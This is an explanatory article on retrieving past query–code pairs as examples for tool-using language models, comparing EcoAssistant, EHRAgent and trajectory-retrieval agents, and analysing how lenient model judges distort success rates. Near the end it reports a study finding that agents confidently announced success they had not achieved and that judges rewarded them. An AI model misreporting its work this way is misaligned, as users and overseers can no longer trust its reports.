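# Retrieving past query–code pairs as demonstrations for tool-using language models, and when it helps

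## What is a retrieved code demonstration?

A retrieved code demonstration is a past request and the code that solved it, which a system finds in a database when a similar request comes in. The system shows the pair to a language model as an example, and the model then writes new code. Developers use this technique for requests that need live or private data, such as share prices, weather or hospital records. The model has to write a program to answer these requests because it can't answer them from its training.

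Zhang, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *EcoAssistant*, asked several language models for the opening price of Microsoft shares in January 2023. A model might have seen the figure in training, but fetching it is more dependable. The model can write a program that requests the price from Alpha Vantage, a supplier of market data, through its application programming interface (API), the set of rules for how other programs request data from the service. The program has to name the right operation, give the company's ticker symbol and an access key, and extract the opening price from the reply. It also has to use a trading day. A program that looks up 1 January 2023 finds no price because that was a Sunday, and the American exchanges were also closed on the Monday.

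Models in 2023 seldom got all this right on the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the code and passed the output or error message back to the model, which could revise its program and try again. They call this execution loop "iterative coding". It works best on mistakes that produce an error message, such as a misspelt parameter. It works less well when a program runs without an error but returns a plausible wrong number, for example because it fetches the closing price instead of the opening one. A demonstration can prevent both kinds of mistake because it shows a whole program that already worked for a request of the same type.

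Most studies measure the benefit as a success rate, the share of requests that a system handles correctly, and give differences in percentage points. They vary widely in how they judge correctness. Some questions, such as those about tomorrow's weather, have no fixed reference answer, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge some experiments and people judge others. Other studies use a far stricter standard and count an output as correct only if it matches a reference answer character for character. Because the standards differ, a system with a 50% success rate in one study may be better than a system with a 70% success rate in another.

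### Learning from the prompt

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, the user's request, and anything else the system adds. A demonstration is a worked example in that text. Models can learn a task from such examples without any change to their weights, the billions of numbers set by training. This is called in-context learning, and the vocabulary around it goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. In the paper's experiments, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fit into the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) that GPT-3 could read at once.

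An example can settle details that an instruction leaves open. Brown and colleagues mention a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might wonder which columns to include. A request for code leaves more of these details open than a request for prose. An example shows which library to import, where the access key goes and what form the answer should take.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or merely recognises one it saw in training. For code that calls outside services, both probably happen. Code that uses Alpha Vantage, a public service, is available on the open web, so a demonstration may only help the model recall what it already learned. For a hospital's private database, the demonstration has to supply the table names and calling conventions, because no public training text contained them.

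### How it differs from documentation, source code and fine-tuning

A query–code pair is a stored request plus the code that solved it. It is one of several things a system can give a model to help it use an API.

Documentation is the most obvious alternative. A manual lists a service's operations and their parameters, and some systems search it for passages that fit a request. *CodeNav* (Gupta, Weihs and Kembhavi, 2024) distinguishes between describing a tool to a model and showing it sample tasks with the matching calls. For the Microsoft question, the manual would describe an operation for monthly prices, and the model would have to assemble the program itself. A stored pair for Apple's price in March would contain the assembled program, with two values to change. However, the manual covers everything the service can do and is available from the first day, whereas a pair exists only after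 a person or system has solved a similar request.

CodeNav retrieves source code from an index of a software repository's functions and classes, which the model searches as it works. One popular library yielded 50,508 snippets from 3,475 files. For each of the top three matches in a search, the model sees either the source code or the function's opening line with a generated summary, whichever is shorter. Source code is the most exact account of what a function does, but it may not include an example of the function solving a user's problem. This approach also requires access to the source code, and customers of a commercial data service normally see only the API.

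Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, usually on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues. With retrieval, a query–code pair added to the database can help with the next request, and an operator can delete it if it is faulty. Retrieval also works with models that a company offers only as a paid service, whose weights customers cannot change. However, a demonstration takes up room in every prompt that uses it, which fine-tuning avoids.

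### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than language models. Case-based reasoning, which grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale in the early 1980s, solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Lockheed's CLAVIER, an early industrial system, used it to lay out composite parts for baking in a large oven. The standard description, usually credited to Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the result, and retain the new case for next time.

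The reuse step was traditionally difficult because a program had to work out how to alter the old solution. Dannenhauer, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2024) gave that job to the language model in *A Case-based Reasoning Approach to Dynamic Few-Shot Prompting for Code Generation*. For the Microsoft request, the system finds the stored Apple request, the model rewrites the program with a new ticker and month, the execution loop exposes any errors, and the system adds the finished pair to the database. *Memento* (2025) expresses the same cycle in symbols. Given a state *s* and a memory *M*, the agent draws a case *c* with probability μ(*c* | *s*, *M*), and the language model then draws an action *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*). The system then adds the state, the action and the resulting reward to *M*. It learns only the retrieval rule μ, while the language model *p* stays fixed.

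The version that language models use today owes at least as much to the discovery that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew five random sets of examples for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Four sets gave accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, and the fifth gave 86.9%.

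To remedy this, they chose the examples by similarity. A separate, smaller network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system computes embeddings for all the stored questions in advance. When a new question arrives, the system computes its embedding and measures how near it is to each stored one, using either straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It then copies the *k* nearest questions, with their answers, into the prompt. On 100 factual questions, the model answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

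On a larger set of factual questions, returning the answer to the nearest stored question scored 24.0%, while giving GPT-3 examples retrieved with the same embeddings scored 40.0%. So GPT-3 was adapting the examples it was given. But some of the gain came from facts in the examples. For instance, GPT-3 correctly answered which city had Zeus as its patron god when the retrieved examples included a question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Supplying facts is a different benefit from showing the model how to do a task, and stored code can provide both, since it may contain facts such as a correct web address or parameter name.

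Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, moved closer to tool use. Their three tasks turn English requests into formal representations, and in one of them, SMCalFlow, the output is a program with API calls for calendars, weather, places and people. They also trained the retriever to find examples that help the model produce the correct output, which are not always the ones worded most like the request. For a training request *x* with known program *y*, they took 50 candidate examples and measured the probability a language model assigned to *y* after reading each candidate *e* and then *x*, written *P*(*y* | *e*, *x*). They labeled the five candidates with the highest probability as good examples and the five with the lowest as bad ones, then trained the retriever to tell the two groups apart using *x* but not *y*.

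Their study also found that 81.2% of the model's programs on SMCalFlow had the same structure as some program in the prompt, once names and other details were masked. Those programs were correct 62.4% of the time, compared with 20.6% for programs with a new structure. Requests similar to one in the store may have been easier to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a model that mostly fills new values into an old structure depends heavily on the store containing the structure a request needs.

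Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022), in *LLM-Planner*, applied the method to agents that act. Their agent follows orders in simulated homes, such as cooking a potato. GPT-3 writes a plan as a series of subgoals (go to the potato, pick it up, go to the microwave), and a conventional controller carries them out. For the store, the researchers sampled just 100 orders with their plans from about 21,000, covering all seven types of task. For each new order, the system computed an embedding with BERT, a language model from Google, and put the nine stored orders at the smallest Euclidean distance into the prompt, since an order to cook an egg is a better guide to cooking a potato than an order to clean a plate.

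With step-by-step instructions, the agent completed 16.4% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. HLSM, an earlier system that the researchers retrained on the same 100 examples, completed 0.6%. The agent's rate is low partly because of its controller, since a correct plan can still fail when the agent cannot find an object it needs. LLM-Planner also revised its plans when the agent got stuck, using a list of the objects the agent had seen so far. This is similar to an execution loop that feeds errors back to a model that writes code.

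In all of these experiments with GPT-3 and its contemporaries, the examples came from existing collections with reference answers. In 2023, EcoAssistant instead stored the system's own accepted solutions. This brought back the retain step of case-based reasoning, along with the risk of keeping a wrong answer.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Examples help" can mean three things, depending on what the researchers compared.

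- **An example against none.** The same model answers with a demonstration and zero-shot. A gain shows that the model benefits from seeing a solution, and says nothing about whether anyone had to search for it.
- **A retrieved example against fixed ones.** The rival prompt shows the same hand-chosen demonstrations for every request. A gain here means that the search adds something over a prompt that a developer could write once and leave alone.
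- **A similar example against a random one.** Both examples come from the same store, in the same number and format, so a gain points to similarity.

Only the comparisons with fixed and random examples test the effect of retrieval. The table shows which of these figures the early studies and Dannenhauer and colleagues report, as percentages of correct answers.

| Study and task | How scored | No example | Fixed | Random | Similar |
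|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues: GPT-3, trivia questions | answer key | 64.3 | – | 71.2 | – |
| Liu and colleagues: GPT-3, factual questions | answer key | – | – | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| Rubin and colleagues: GPT-Neo, SMCalFlow programs | exact match | – | – | 8.9 | 43.6 |
| Song and colleagues: GPT-3, household plans | exact match | – | – | 17.5 | 40.6 |
| Dannenhauer and colleagues: GPT-4, Python programs | human judge | 70.0 | 76.7 | – | 80.0 |

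Similar examples beat random ones by 13 to 35 points here, and the retriever that Rubin and colleagues trained reached 54.3% on SMCalFlow. Gains this large are unlikely for ordinary Python. SMCalFlow programs use a specialised notation that a model can hardly guess, and the scoring rejects any program that differs from the reference by a single character, so an unrelated example helps very little. Similar examples can also do worse than random ones. On a set of trivia questions, Liu and colleagues got 57.5% with similar examples and 59.2% with random ones when they used a general-purpose embedding network to find the similar examples. A network further trained to judge sentence similarity raised the score for similar examples to 62.4%.

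Dannenhauer and colleagues come nearest to the case of the Microsoft request, with a current-style task and fixed examples as a rival. Their test had 30 requests, so the percentages stand for nine failures with no example, seven with three fixed examples and six with three retrieved ones. Retrieval beat the fixed prompt by a single request, which could easily be chance. They had expected a wider gap and suspected that their test requests were too much alike, which is plausible: where requests resemble one another, any three examples will fit most of them. (Their fixed examples were a random pick from the store of 41, and a careful developer might have chosen better.)

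The mix of questions in the store matters just as much when comparing similarity search with random examples. If a store mixes questions about shares, weather and restaurants, a random example for the Microsoft request will usually call the wrong service, and similarity search will look very good just by finding an example that calls the right one. A developer could get that part of the benefit without search by using one fixed example per service. Zhang and colleagues tested EcoAssistant with and without a retrieved pair, but not with fixed or random examples, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of having any working example.

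## How are past solutions stored, found and put into the prompt?

EcoAssistant uses one of the simplest versions of the cycle. It searches once per request, retrieves a single pair, gives the model up to five turns to get its program working, and stores the result if a judge accepts it.

### Finding the closest request

Zhang and colleagues computed embeddings with multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1, a free network from the Sentence Transformers project. The network's information page, Sentence Transformers' *multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1*, lists 768 numbers per embedding. The project trained the network on 215 million question–answer pairs from sources such as Stack Exchange and Yahoo Answers, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*. EcoAssistant embeds only the request, so the code does not affect the search. It then retrieves the closest past request together with its code.

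The system measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Given a new request *q* and a store *L* of past requests *q*ᵢ with their code *c*ᵢ, top-k selection is then

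*E*(*q*) = the *k* pairs (*q*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) in *L* with the highest sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

where sim is whatever similarity measure the system uses. EcoAssistant uses the cosine and sets *k* to 1.

Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 768, and that the request for Microsoft's opening price had the embedding (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The three stored requests in this example also have length 5, so each similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by 25.

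| Stored request | Embedding | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's opening price, March 2023 | (4, 3, 0) | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 0.96 |
| Tomorrow's weather in Oslo | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 12 + 0 = 12 | 0.48 |
| A late-night pharmacy in Montreal | (0, 0, 5) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

The Apple request has the highest score, so its program goes into the prompt. With *k* = 2, the weather program would go in as well. EcoAssistant sets no minimum score, so if the store held only the weather and pharmacy requests, the model would get the weather program as its example for a question about shares.

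The choice of measure can change which past request ranks first. Sentence Transformers tuned this network for the dot product, which is the sum of products without the division by length. The two measures agree when all embeddings are equally long, as they are here. But a weather embedding ten times as long, (0, 30, 40), would still have a cosine of 0.48, while its dot product would be 120, well above the Apple request's 24. A related network tuned for cosine does almost exactly as well on the project's own search tests (57.5 against 57.6), so a developer can avoid the mismatch with little loss in search quality. EcoAssistant keeps its pairs in Chroma, an open-source database for embeddings. Chroma's documentation gives squared Euclidean distance as the default, so a developer who wants cosine has to select it.

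### What the model reads

EcoAssistant's prompt has three parts. The names of the available services and their access keys come first, then the retrieved pair, then the new request. For the Microsoft question it would look roughly like this (the wording and code are illustrative):

```
Services and keys
  Alpha Vantage: 3fa91c07

A past request and the code that solved it
  What was Apple's opening price for March 2023?

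  import requests
  url = "..."   # Alpha Vantage's address
  reply = requests.get(url, params={
      "function": "TIME_SERIES_MONTHLY",
      "symbol": "AAPL",
      "apikey": "3fa91c07"}).json()
  months = reply["Monthly Time Series"]
  day = next(d for d in months if d.startswith("2023-03"))
  print(months[day]["1. open"])

New request
  What was Microsoft's opening price for January 2023?
```

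The model has to change AAPL to MSFT and 2023-03 to 2023-01. Everything else can stay the same, including details that are hard to guess, such as the label "1. open" for the opening price. The program also avoids the January holiday problem because it looks for any entry in the right month, not a specific day. Without the middle part, the model would have only the service's name and key, since Zhang and colleagues put no documentation in the prompt.

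In their walk-through of the system, Zhang and colleagues explain that they put a random string in the prompt in place of each service's API key. The real key is swapped in only when the code runs, so the company that hosts the language model never receives it.

### Running, judging and storing

In the execution loop, a small program extracts the code from each reply and runs it on the local machine. If a reply contains no code, the program sends the model a standard reminder to finish if everything is done. The conversation ends when the model writes an agreed closing word, after five turns, or when the conversation exceeds the model's context window. None of these endings guarantees that the answer is right, so the system needs a judge.

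When the judge marks a request as solved, the system stores the request and the final program without the failed attempts or error messages, so a later model starts from the version that worked. After a failure, EcoAssistant can move to a stronger, more expensive model, for example from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4. All the models share one store, so when GPT-4 solves a request that the cheaper model couldn't, the cheaper model can use that program as an example next time.

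Zhang and colleagues designed the system for users who report whether they got what they asked for. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 played the user. It read the whole conversation and answered yes or no, with an instruction to fail any request whose code had not run successfully. When Zhang and colleagues compared these verdicts with people's, GPT-4 had passed every conversation that people considered successful, but people agreed with only 66% to 85% of its passes, depending on the system under test. If GPT-4 alone decides which programs are stored, about 15% to 34% of them may be wrong, and the search can retrieve them as demonstrations.

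### EHRAgent: the four questions with the nearest wording

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same cycle to hospital records. Clinicians ask questions in English, and GPT-4 writes Python code to answer them from a database of linked tables. One of the test databases has 17 tables, and a question about it needs 2.5 of them on average. The code therefore has to use the right table for, say, prescriptions, and the right identifier to link it to a patient's admissions.

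EHRAgent's prompt is longer than EcoAssistant's. It describes the tables and the available functions, shows four worked examples, and adds background notes that the model has written for the question. The researchers wrote the first four examples by hand, choosing them to use every function, cover as many tables as possible and vary in wording. Once the system has solved some questions, it replaces these with the four stored examples most similar to the new question. EHRAgent also allows up to ten steps of running and revising code, compared with EcoAssistant's five, and after an error it asks a model for the likely cause before the next attempt.

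Shi and colleagues search by comparing questions with edit distance (Levenshtein distance) rather than embeddings. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "Drug" is one substitution away from "drum" but seven edits away from "medicine", even though "drug" and "medicine" mean nearly the same. The similarity in the top-k formula is the negative of this distance, so closer matches score higher, and *k* is 4.

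In the paper's example, this measure picks up past questions that also ask for a count, though not of lab tests. The new question asks how many times a certain patient had a pH lab test last month. The four handmade examples ask about a maximum cost, whether a patient received a certain infusion, the name of a procedure and the date of a blood test, so none involves counting. All four retrieved questions ask how many times a patient had something, so their programs already contain the counting logic. But these questions are about a prescription, a fluid intake and two procedures, so the model still has to find the right table from the descriptions and background notes.

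Edit distance suits these questions because the benchmark builds them from templates, with slots for the patient, the drug or the date. Two questions from the same template share most of their characters and usually need similar code. Clinicians typing freely would phrase the same question in many ways, so edit distance would probably miss more useful matches.

### Searching again at every step

Both systems search once, before the model writes anything. That works when a single program answers the request, but some agents take dozens of actions, and an example that helps with the first may be useless for the twentieth. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) therefore search throughout the task. One of their tests is ALFWorld, a text version of household chores like those in LLM-Planner. The agent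 has up to 30 steps to complete a chore such as heating a potato and putting it on a table.

Their store holds trajectories instead of query–code pairs. Each trajectory contains the goal, the agent's plan and a series of steps. Each step includes what the agent observed, its written reasoning and the action it took.

1. It searches with the goal alone and shows the model the plans from the most similar past tasks. The model writes a plan.
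2. It searches with the goal, the new plan and the first observation. The model reads the results and writes its reasoning for the first step.
3. It searches with the goal, the plan and that reasoning. The model chooses an action, and the search repeats after each new piece of reasoning.

A full 30-step task therefore involves 32 searches. The later searches use the agent's reasoning instead of its observations because the reasoning is in ordinary English, which a general-purpose embedding network handles well, while observations can be in a format specific to one environment.

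When a search uses several terms, the system computes a cosine similarity for each and averages them, so a stored task that scores 0.9 on its goal and 0.7 on its plan scores 0.8 overall. The paper describes this in one place as a single average over all the terms, but its pseudocode works in two stages. It first ranks whole trajectories by their average score on goal and plan and keeps the best *k*. Within each of those, it finds the step whose observation or reasoning is most similar to the current one and puts only that step and its neighbours into the prompt, five steps at most. For example, an agent holding a potato in front of a closed microwave would get the few steps in which earlier agents opened the microwave, without the steps in which they found the kitchen.

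On shorter tasks, the agent writes no plan, and trajectories are ranked by the goal alone. One of these tasks is InterCode-SQL, where the agent most resembles the other two systems because it writes database queries.

### How many examples, and where do the first ones come from?

EcoAssistant retrieves one example, EHRAgent four, and Sarukkai and colleagues six or ten, depending on the task. In a follow-up by much the same group, *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model, examples from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ALFWorld, going from one example to four raised the success rate from 75% to 86% and the cost per task by 54%. Going from four to ten added 1.5 points to the success rate and another 76% to the cost. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, calendar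 and other apps, the success rate rose from 49% with one example to a peak of 57% with five, and more examples brought no consistent gain. One example may still be enough for EcoAssistant, since a single stored program can answer the whole request.

A new store has nothing to retrieve. EcoAssistant starts with an empty store, so its first request gets no demonstration, and if requests on different topics are mixed, the first question about shares may well get a program for weather. Shi and colleagues avoid this by starting with their four handmade examples. Sarukkai and colleagues also start with examples from people, 18 of them for ALFWorld. They also tested an empty store on Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines elements to make new ones. The agent that started with an empty store kept improving as it collected its own successes, but after 4,000 training tasks it had still not caught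 up with the agent that began with a handful of human examples.

Early examples matter because each success enters the store and influences the next attempt, so a clumsy method that happens to work can spread. Sarukkai and colleagues ran the same procedure five times on InterCode-SQL and got noticeably different success rates, which they attributed to early chance differences that grew as the store filled.

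The alternative is to fill the store before the system goes into use. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first worked through 500 ALFWorld tasks and 147 AppWorld tasks. The store then stayed fixed while a cheaper model worked on new tasks. The full system also hands a step to Claude when the cheaper model's answers disagree with one another. It costs 2.4 cents per task, compared with 5.9 cents for Claude alone, so the 500 ALFWorld examples, which cost $29.50, pay for themselves after 843 tasks. A smaller store can work nearly as well, as the success rate was 84% with 100 examples and 87% with 500.

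A pre-filled store works from the first request, but someone must first collect tasks that resemble later requests. A fixed store also never gains solutions to new types of request. EcoAssistant's shared store is a compromise, since it grows as users ask questions and can take solutions to the hardest ones from the strongest model.

The research systems can also judge success in ways that few real services could. Shi and colleagues had a reference answer to every question, because the benchmark comes with correct database queries, and their main system stored only solutions that matched. The test environments that Sarukkai and colleagues used report success or failure at the end of each task. But clinicians usually ask a hospital database a question because nobody has the answer to hand. Users can report an obvious failure, such as an error message or a pharmacy in the wrong city, but they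 may not notice that a count of patients is slightly off.

### What the search costs, and why it needs no training

The search takes very little time. Sentence Transformers lists EcoAssistant's embedding network at 170 queries per second on an ordinary processor, or about six milliseconds each, and at 4,000 per second on a graphics processor. Comparing the resulting embedding with a few hundred stored ones is faster still. For large stores, Chroma saves time by comparing the new request with only some of the stored embeddings. It links each embedding to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers, with only a few widely spaced embeddings at the top. A search starts there, moves towards the embeddings closest to the new request, and then drops down one layer at a time to search among more of them.

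This shortcut can miss the best match. In one example, Chroma searched 50,000 embeddings for one that was already stored there. It missed the embedding in a 5.3-millisecond search with a quick setting, but found it in 7.5 milliseconds with more thorough settings. Sarukkai and colleagues used an exact search instead, which is practical for the few thousand trajectories in their largest stores. Zhang and colleagues expected trouble only with millions of requests, and suggested deleting the less useful pairs.

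These delays are tiny compared with the time the language model takes. In Zhang and colleagues' test of systems that run without user feedback, GPT-4 took about 53 seconds per request without retrieval and 39 seconds with it, even though the retrieval version also included a GPT-4 judge. A good example saves time because the model needs fewer attempts.

Prompt length is the larger expense. Providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and the demonstration stays in the conversation, so the model reads it again at every turn. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai and colleagues found that input text accounted for most of the cost of their agents. Searching again at every step cost less than searching once and putting whole trajectories into the prompt at the start, with no loss of accuracy, because the model read only the relevant excerpts. A larger store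 also lowered the cost. With 20 ALFWorld examples, the cheap model cost 58% as much as Claude, and with 500 it cost 43%, because better matches helped it finish in fewer steps.

None of the three systems trains a language model, and the embedding networks are ready-made, so only the store changes. Adding a pair takes one embedding and one database entry, except in EHRAgent, which uses edit distance and needs no embedding. Because the pairs are plain text, an operator can switch to a different language model and keep the store. Switching to a different embedding network requires recomputing every embedding, since embeddings from two networks are not comparable.

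Training a model on the stored examples can work better than retrieving them, but it can also fail. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on their ALFWorld examples, and it completed 94% of tasks, more than the same model did with retrieval alone. On AppWorld, the fine-tuning services failed to process their examples, and an open model they trained themselves completed no tasks. The same examples had worked as demonstrations as soon as they were stored.

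## How much do retrieved solutions help with weather, place and stock queries?

In 2023, a retrieved solution nearly doubled GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate on place and weather queries and quadrupled it on stock queries. The stronger GPT-4 gained 3 points on places, nothing on weather and 16 points on stocks. These results come from the EcoAssistant study, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the figures are historical, but the study is detailed enough to show where the gains came from.

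### Three sets of 100 requests

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from each of three collections, each with its own service: Google Places for questions about shops and restaurants, WeatherAPI for current conditions and forecasts, and Alpha Vantage for share prices. With no documentation in the prompt, the model had to rely on its training to call the service. GPT-4 was the judge, and the figures below are averages of three runs. Llama-2-13B-chat is a small open model from Meta.

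| Model | Requests | Success without retrieval (%) | Success with retrieval (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Places | 39.33 | 77.33 | +38 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Weather | 46.00 | 79.67 | +34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Stock | 17.00 | 68.00 | +51 |
| GPT-4 | Places | 85.00 | 88.00 | +3 |
| GPT-4 | Weather | 87.33 | 87.33 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Stock | 59.33 | 75.00 | +16 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Places | 27.00 | 56.00 | +29 |
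| Llama-2-13B-chat | Weather | 6.33 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Stock | 6.67 | 31.33 | +25 |

Both GPT models gained most on stock requests. A model that has to guess how Alpha Vantage works can get the operation name, the layout of the reply or the odd label for the opening price wrong, and a stored program shows all three. The stock requests are also unusually alike, although Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023), who created them for *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, considered their collection diverse enough. They wrote a few requests by hand, had ChatGPT generate similar ones and removed the poor ones. They designed the stock questions to ask for the opening, closing, highest or lowest price of one share on one day or in one month, so a few good stored programs cover most of what can come up.

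Weather requests leave more for the model to do. One asked for sunrise and sunset times in Paris "this upcoming Wednesday", so the program needed the right date as well as the right call. GPT-3.5 managed this when given an example. GPT-4 could apparently do most weather requests from memory, so examples could add little.

Llama started at about 6.3% on both weather and stock requests, but it improved more on stock requests, where it reached 31%. This may be because a stock program often needs only a new ticker and date, while Llama could not make the larger changes that a weather program needed. A slow start is a less likely explanation. In these single-model runs, the store held only the model's own successes, so Llama would need about 16 requests (1 ÷ 0.063) to get its first program to retrieve, but that was true for stock requests too.

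Adding a retrieved example raised the cost of 100 stock requests from 36 to 50 cents for GPT-3.5, but lowered it from $18.49 to $14.33 for GPT-4 because GPT-4 needed fewer attempts. By the judge's count, GPT-3.5 with an example did better on stock requests than GPT-4 without one (68% against 59%), at less than a thirtieth of the cost.

### Did the judge hide GPT-4's gains?

The 87% score came from a judge that was too lenient, so a lack of room for improvement may not explain GPT-4's small gains on places and weather. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with human judges on 100 of the 300 requests. For each request, they chose a program that one of the models had written, corrected it if necessary, and compared the answers with the program's output.

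People accepted 25% of GPT-3.5's answers without retrieval and 45% with it. For GPT-4, acceptance rose from 59% to 78%. GPT-4 gained 19 points, almost as many as GPT-3.5's 20. Both gains are larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of 100.

Since the GPT-4 judge's only mistakes were wrong answers that it passed, their effect is easy to work out. If *S* is the share of answers that people accept, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, then the judge's score *J* is

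*J* = *S* + (1 − *S*) *f*

Zhang and colleagues published the judge's accuracy (how often its verdict matched the human one) and its precision (how often people agreed with a pass). These two figures are enough to recover approximate counts. The totals below are slightly under 100 because those totals fit the published percentages.

| System | People accepted | GPT-4 judge passed | Wrong answers that the judge passed |
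|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no example | 25 of 97 | 33 of 97 | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| GPT-3.5, retrieved example | 45 of 98 | 62 of 98 | 17 of 53 (32%) |
| GPT-4, no example | 58 of 97 | 77 of 97 | 19 of 39 (49%) |
| GPT-4, retrieved example | 78 of 99 | 92 of 99 | 14 of 21 (67%) |

So the judge would indeed have understated GPT-4's gain, at about 14 points when people found 19. It would have overstated GPT-3.5's gain, at about 29 points when people found 20. This happened because *f* was not constant. Many of GPT-3.5's failures were programs that did not run, which the judge was instructed to fail. The judge missed wrong answers much more often when the program ran, and more programs ran with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and with examples than without.

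But leniency explains only part of the difference between the two tests. Across the three separate sets, the judge's scores for GPT-4 rose by an average of 6 points, well below the 14 points they would have risen on the mixed set of 100 requests. The particular requests in the sample may account for the rest.

The data also can't show whether GPT-4's flat weather score hides an improvement, because the human results are not split by topic. If the judge passed half of the wrong weather answers, its 87% would correspond to a true success rate of about 75%, which leaves plenty of room for a gain. But if *f* rose to 67% once examples were in use, as it did on the mixed hundred, the same 87% would correspond to a true rate of about 62%, and the examples would have done harm. For GPT-4, it is therefore safest to quote the human-judged figures and treat the single-topic results as unreliable.

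Other judges of the period had the same weakness. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 model-based judges with experts on 1,302 records of agents using websites. Experts agreed with only 69.8% of the passes given by even the most precise judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for the cause in customer-service tasks and found that judges gave higher scores to agents that confidently announced success, whether or not the agents had done what they announced. A program that prints a plausible share price probably sways judges in a similar way.

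Newer judges can be far more reliable. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, each about one item in a scoring guide. Some now tend to be too strict instead, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which agreed with expert annotators 86% of the time in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026).

### Why one model made more calls and the other fewer

The human-judged test also recorded how often the system called each model. Both averages improved with an example. GPT-3.5's rose from 2.42 to 2.91 calls per request, while GPT-4's fell from 3.12 to 2.57.

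Without an example, GPT-3.5 often failed to write its code in a form the execution loop could extract and run. The loop then sent its standard reminder, and the conversation ended early with no answer. An example showed the model what a complete program looks like, so its code ran and produced output or an error that the model could use. The model made more calls because it now got as far as debugging.

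GPT-4 could already write code that ran, and an example gave it a better first draft. A normal solution takes at least two calls, one to write the program and one to turn its output into an answer, so 2.57 calls is not far above the minimum. A good first draft also helps because the loop stops after five turns. A model that uses three turns to find the right operation has only two left to detect that it fetched data for the wrong day.

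In the last table, retrieving an example cut GPT-4's obvious failures, which the judge caught, by about two thirds, from 20 to 7. It cut the plausible ones, which the judge passed, by only about a quarter, from 19 to 14. For GPT-3.5, obvious failures fell from 64 to 36, but plausible ones rose from 8 to 17. Some programs that used to crash now ran and gave a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 was much better overall, but users had more reason to check its answers.

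### Thinking step by step

Zhang and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers. To do this, they added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt.

According to the GPT-4 judge, the sentence raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 22 points on places, 23 on weather and 33 on stock, which is 58% to 68% of the gain from the retrieved example. Yet the sentence contains no information about any service. Evidently, GPT-3.5 had more information about these services than its first scores suggested, and much of its difficulty was in writing a proper program. Part of the example's benefit to GPT-3.5 may therefore have had little to do with the content of the stored solution.

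The benefits of the two methods did not add up when they were combined. GPT-3.5 scored 1 to 7 points lower with both than with the example alone, and it cost more because its outputs were longer. With both, Llama's success rate on stock requests dropped from 31% to 14%. The sentence without an example lowered GPT-4's score by 2 to 12 points. With both, GPT-4 scored 78% on stock requests, compared with 75% for the example alone, a difference of eight answers in 300.

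An example is better value than the sentence for GPT-3.5. On stock requests, the model scored 68% with an example, at 50 cents per hundred requests, compared with 50% at 84 cents with the sentence. But the sentence works from the first request, when the store is still empty.

### The order of requests

The examples a system can retrieve depend on what users asked before, so an unlucky order of requests could leave it without useful ones for a long time. To test whether order mattered, Zhang and colleagues combined all 300 requests, shuffled them three times and counted successes as each sequence went on. The success curves were much the same in all three orders, for each model and for the full system.

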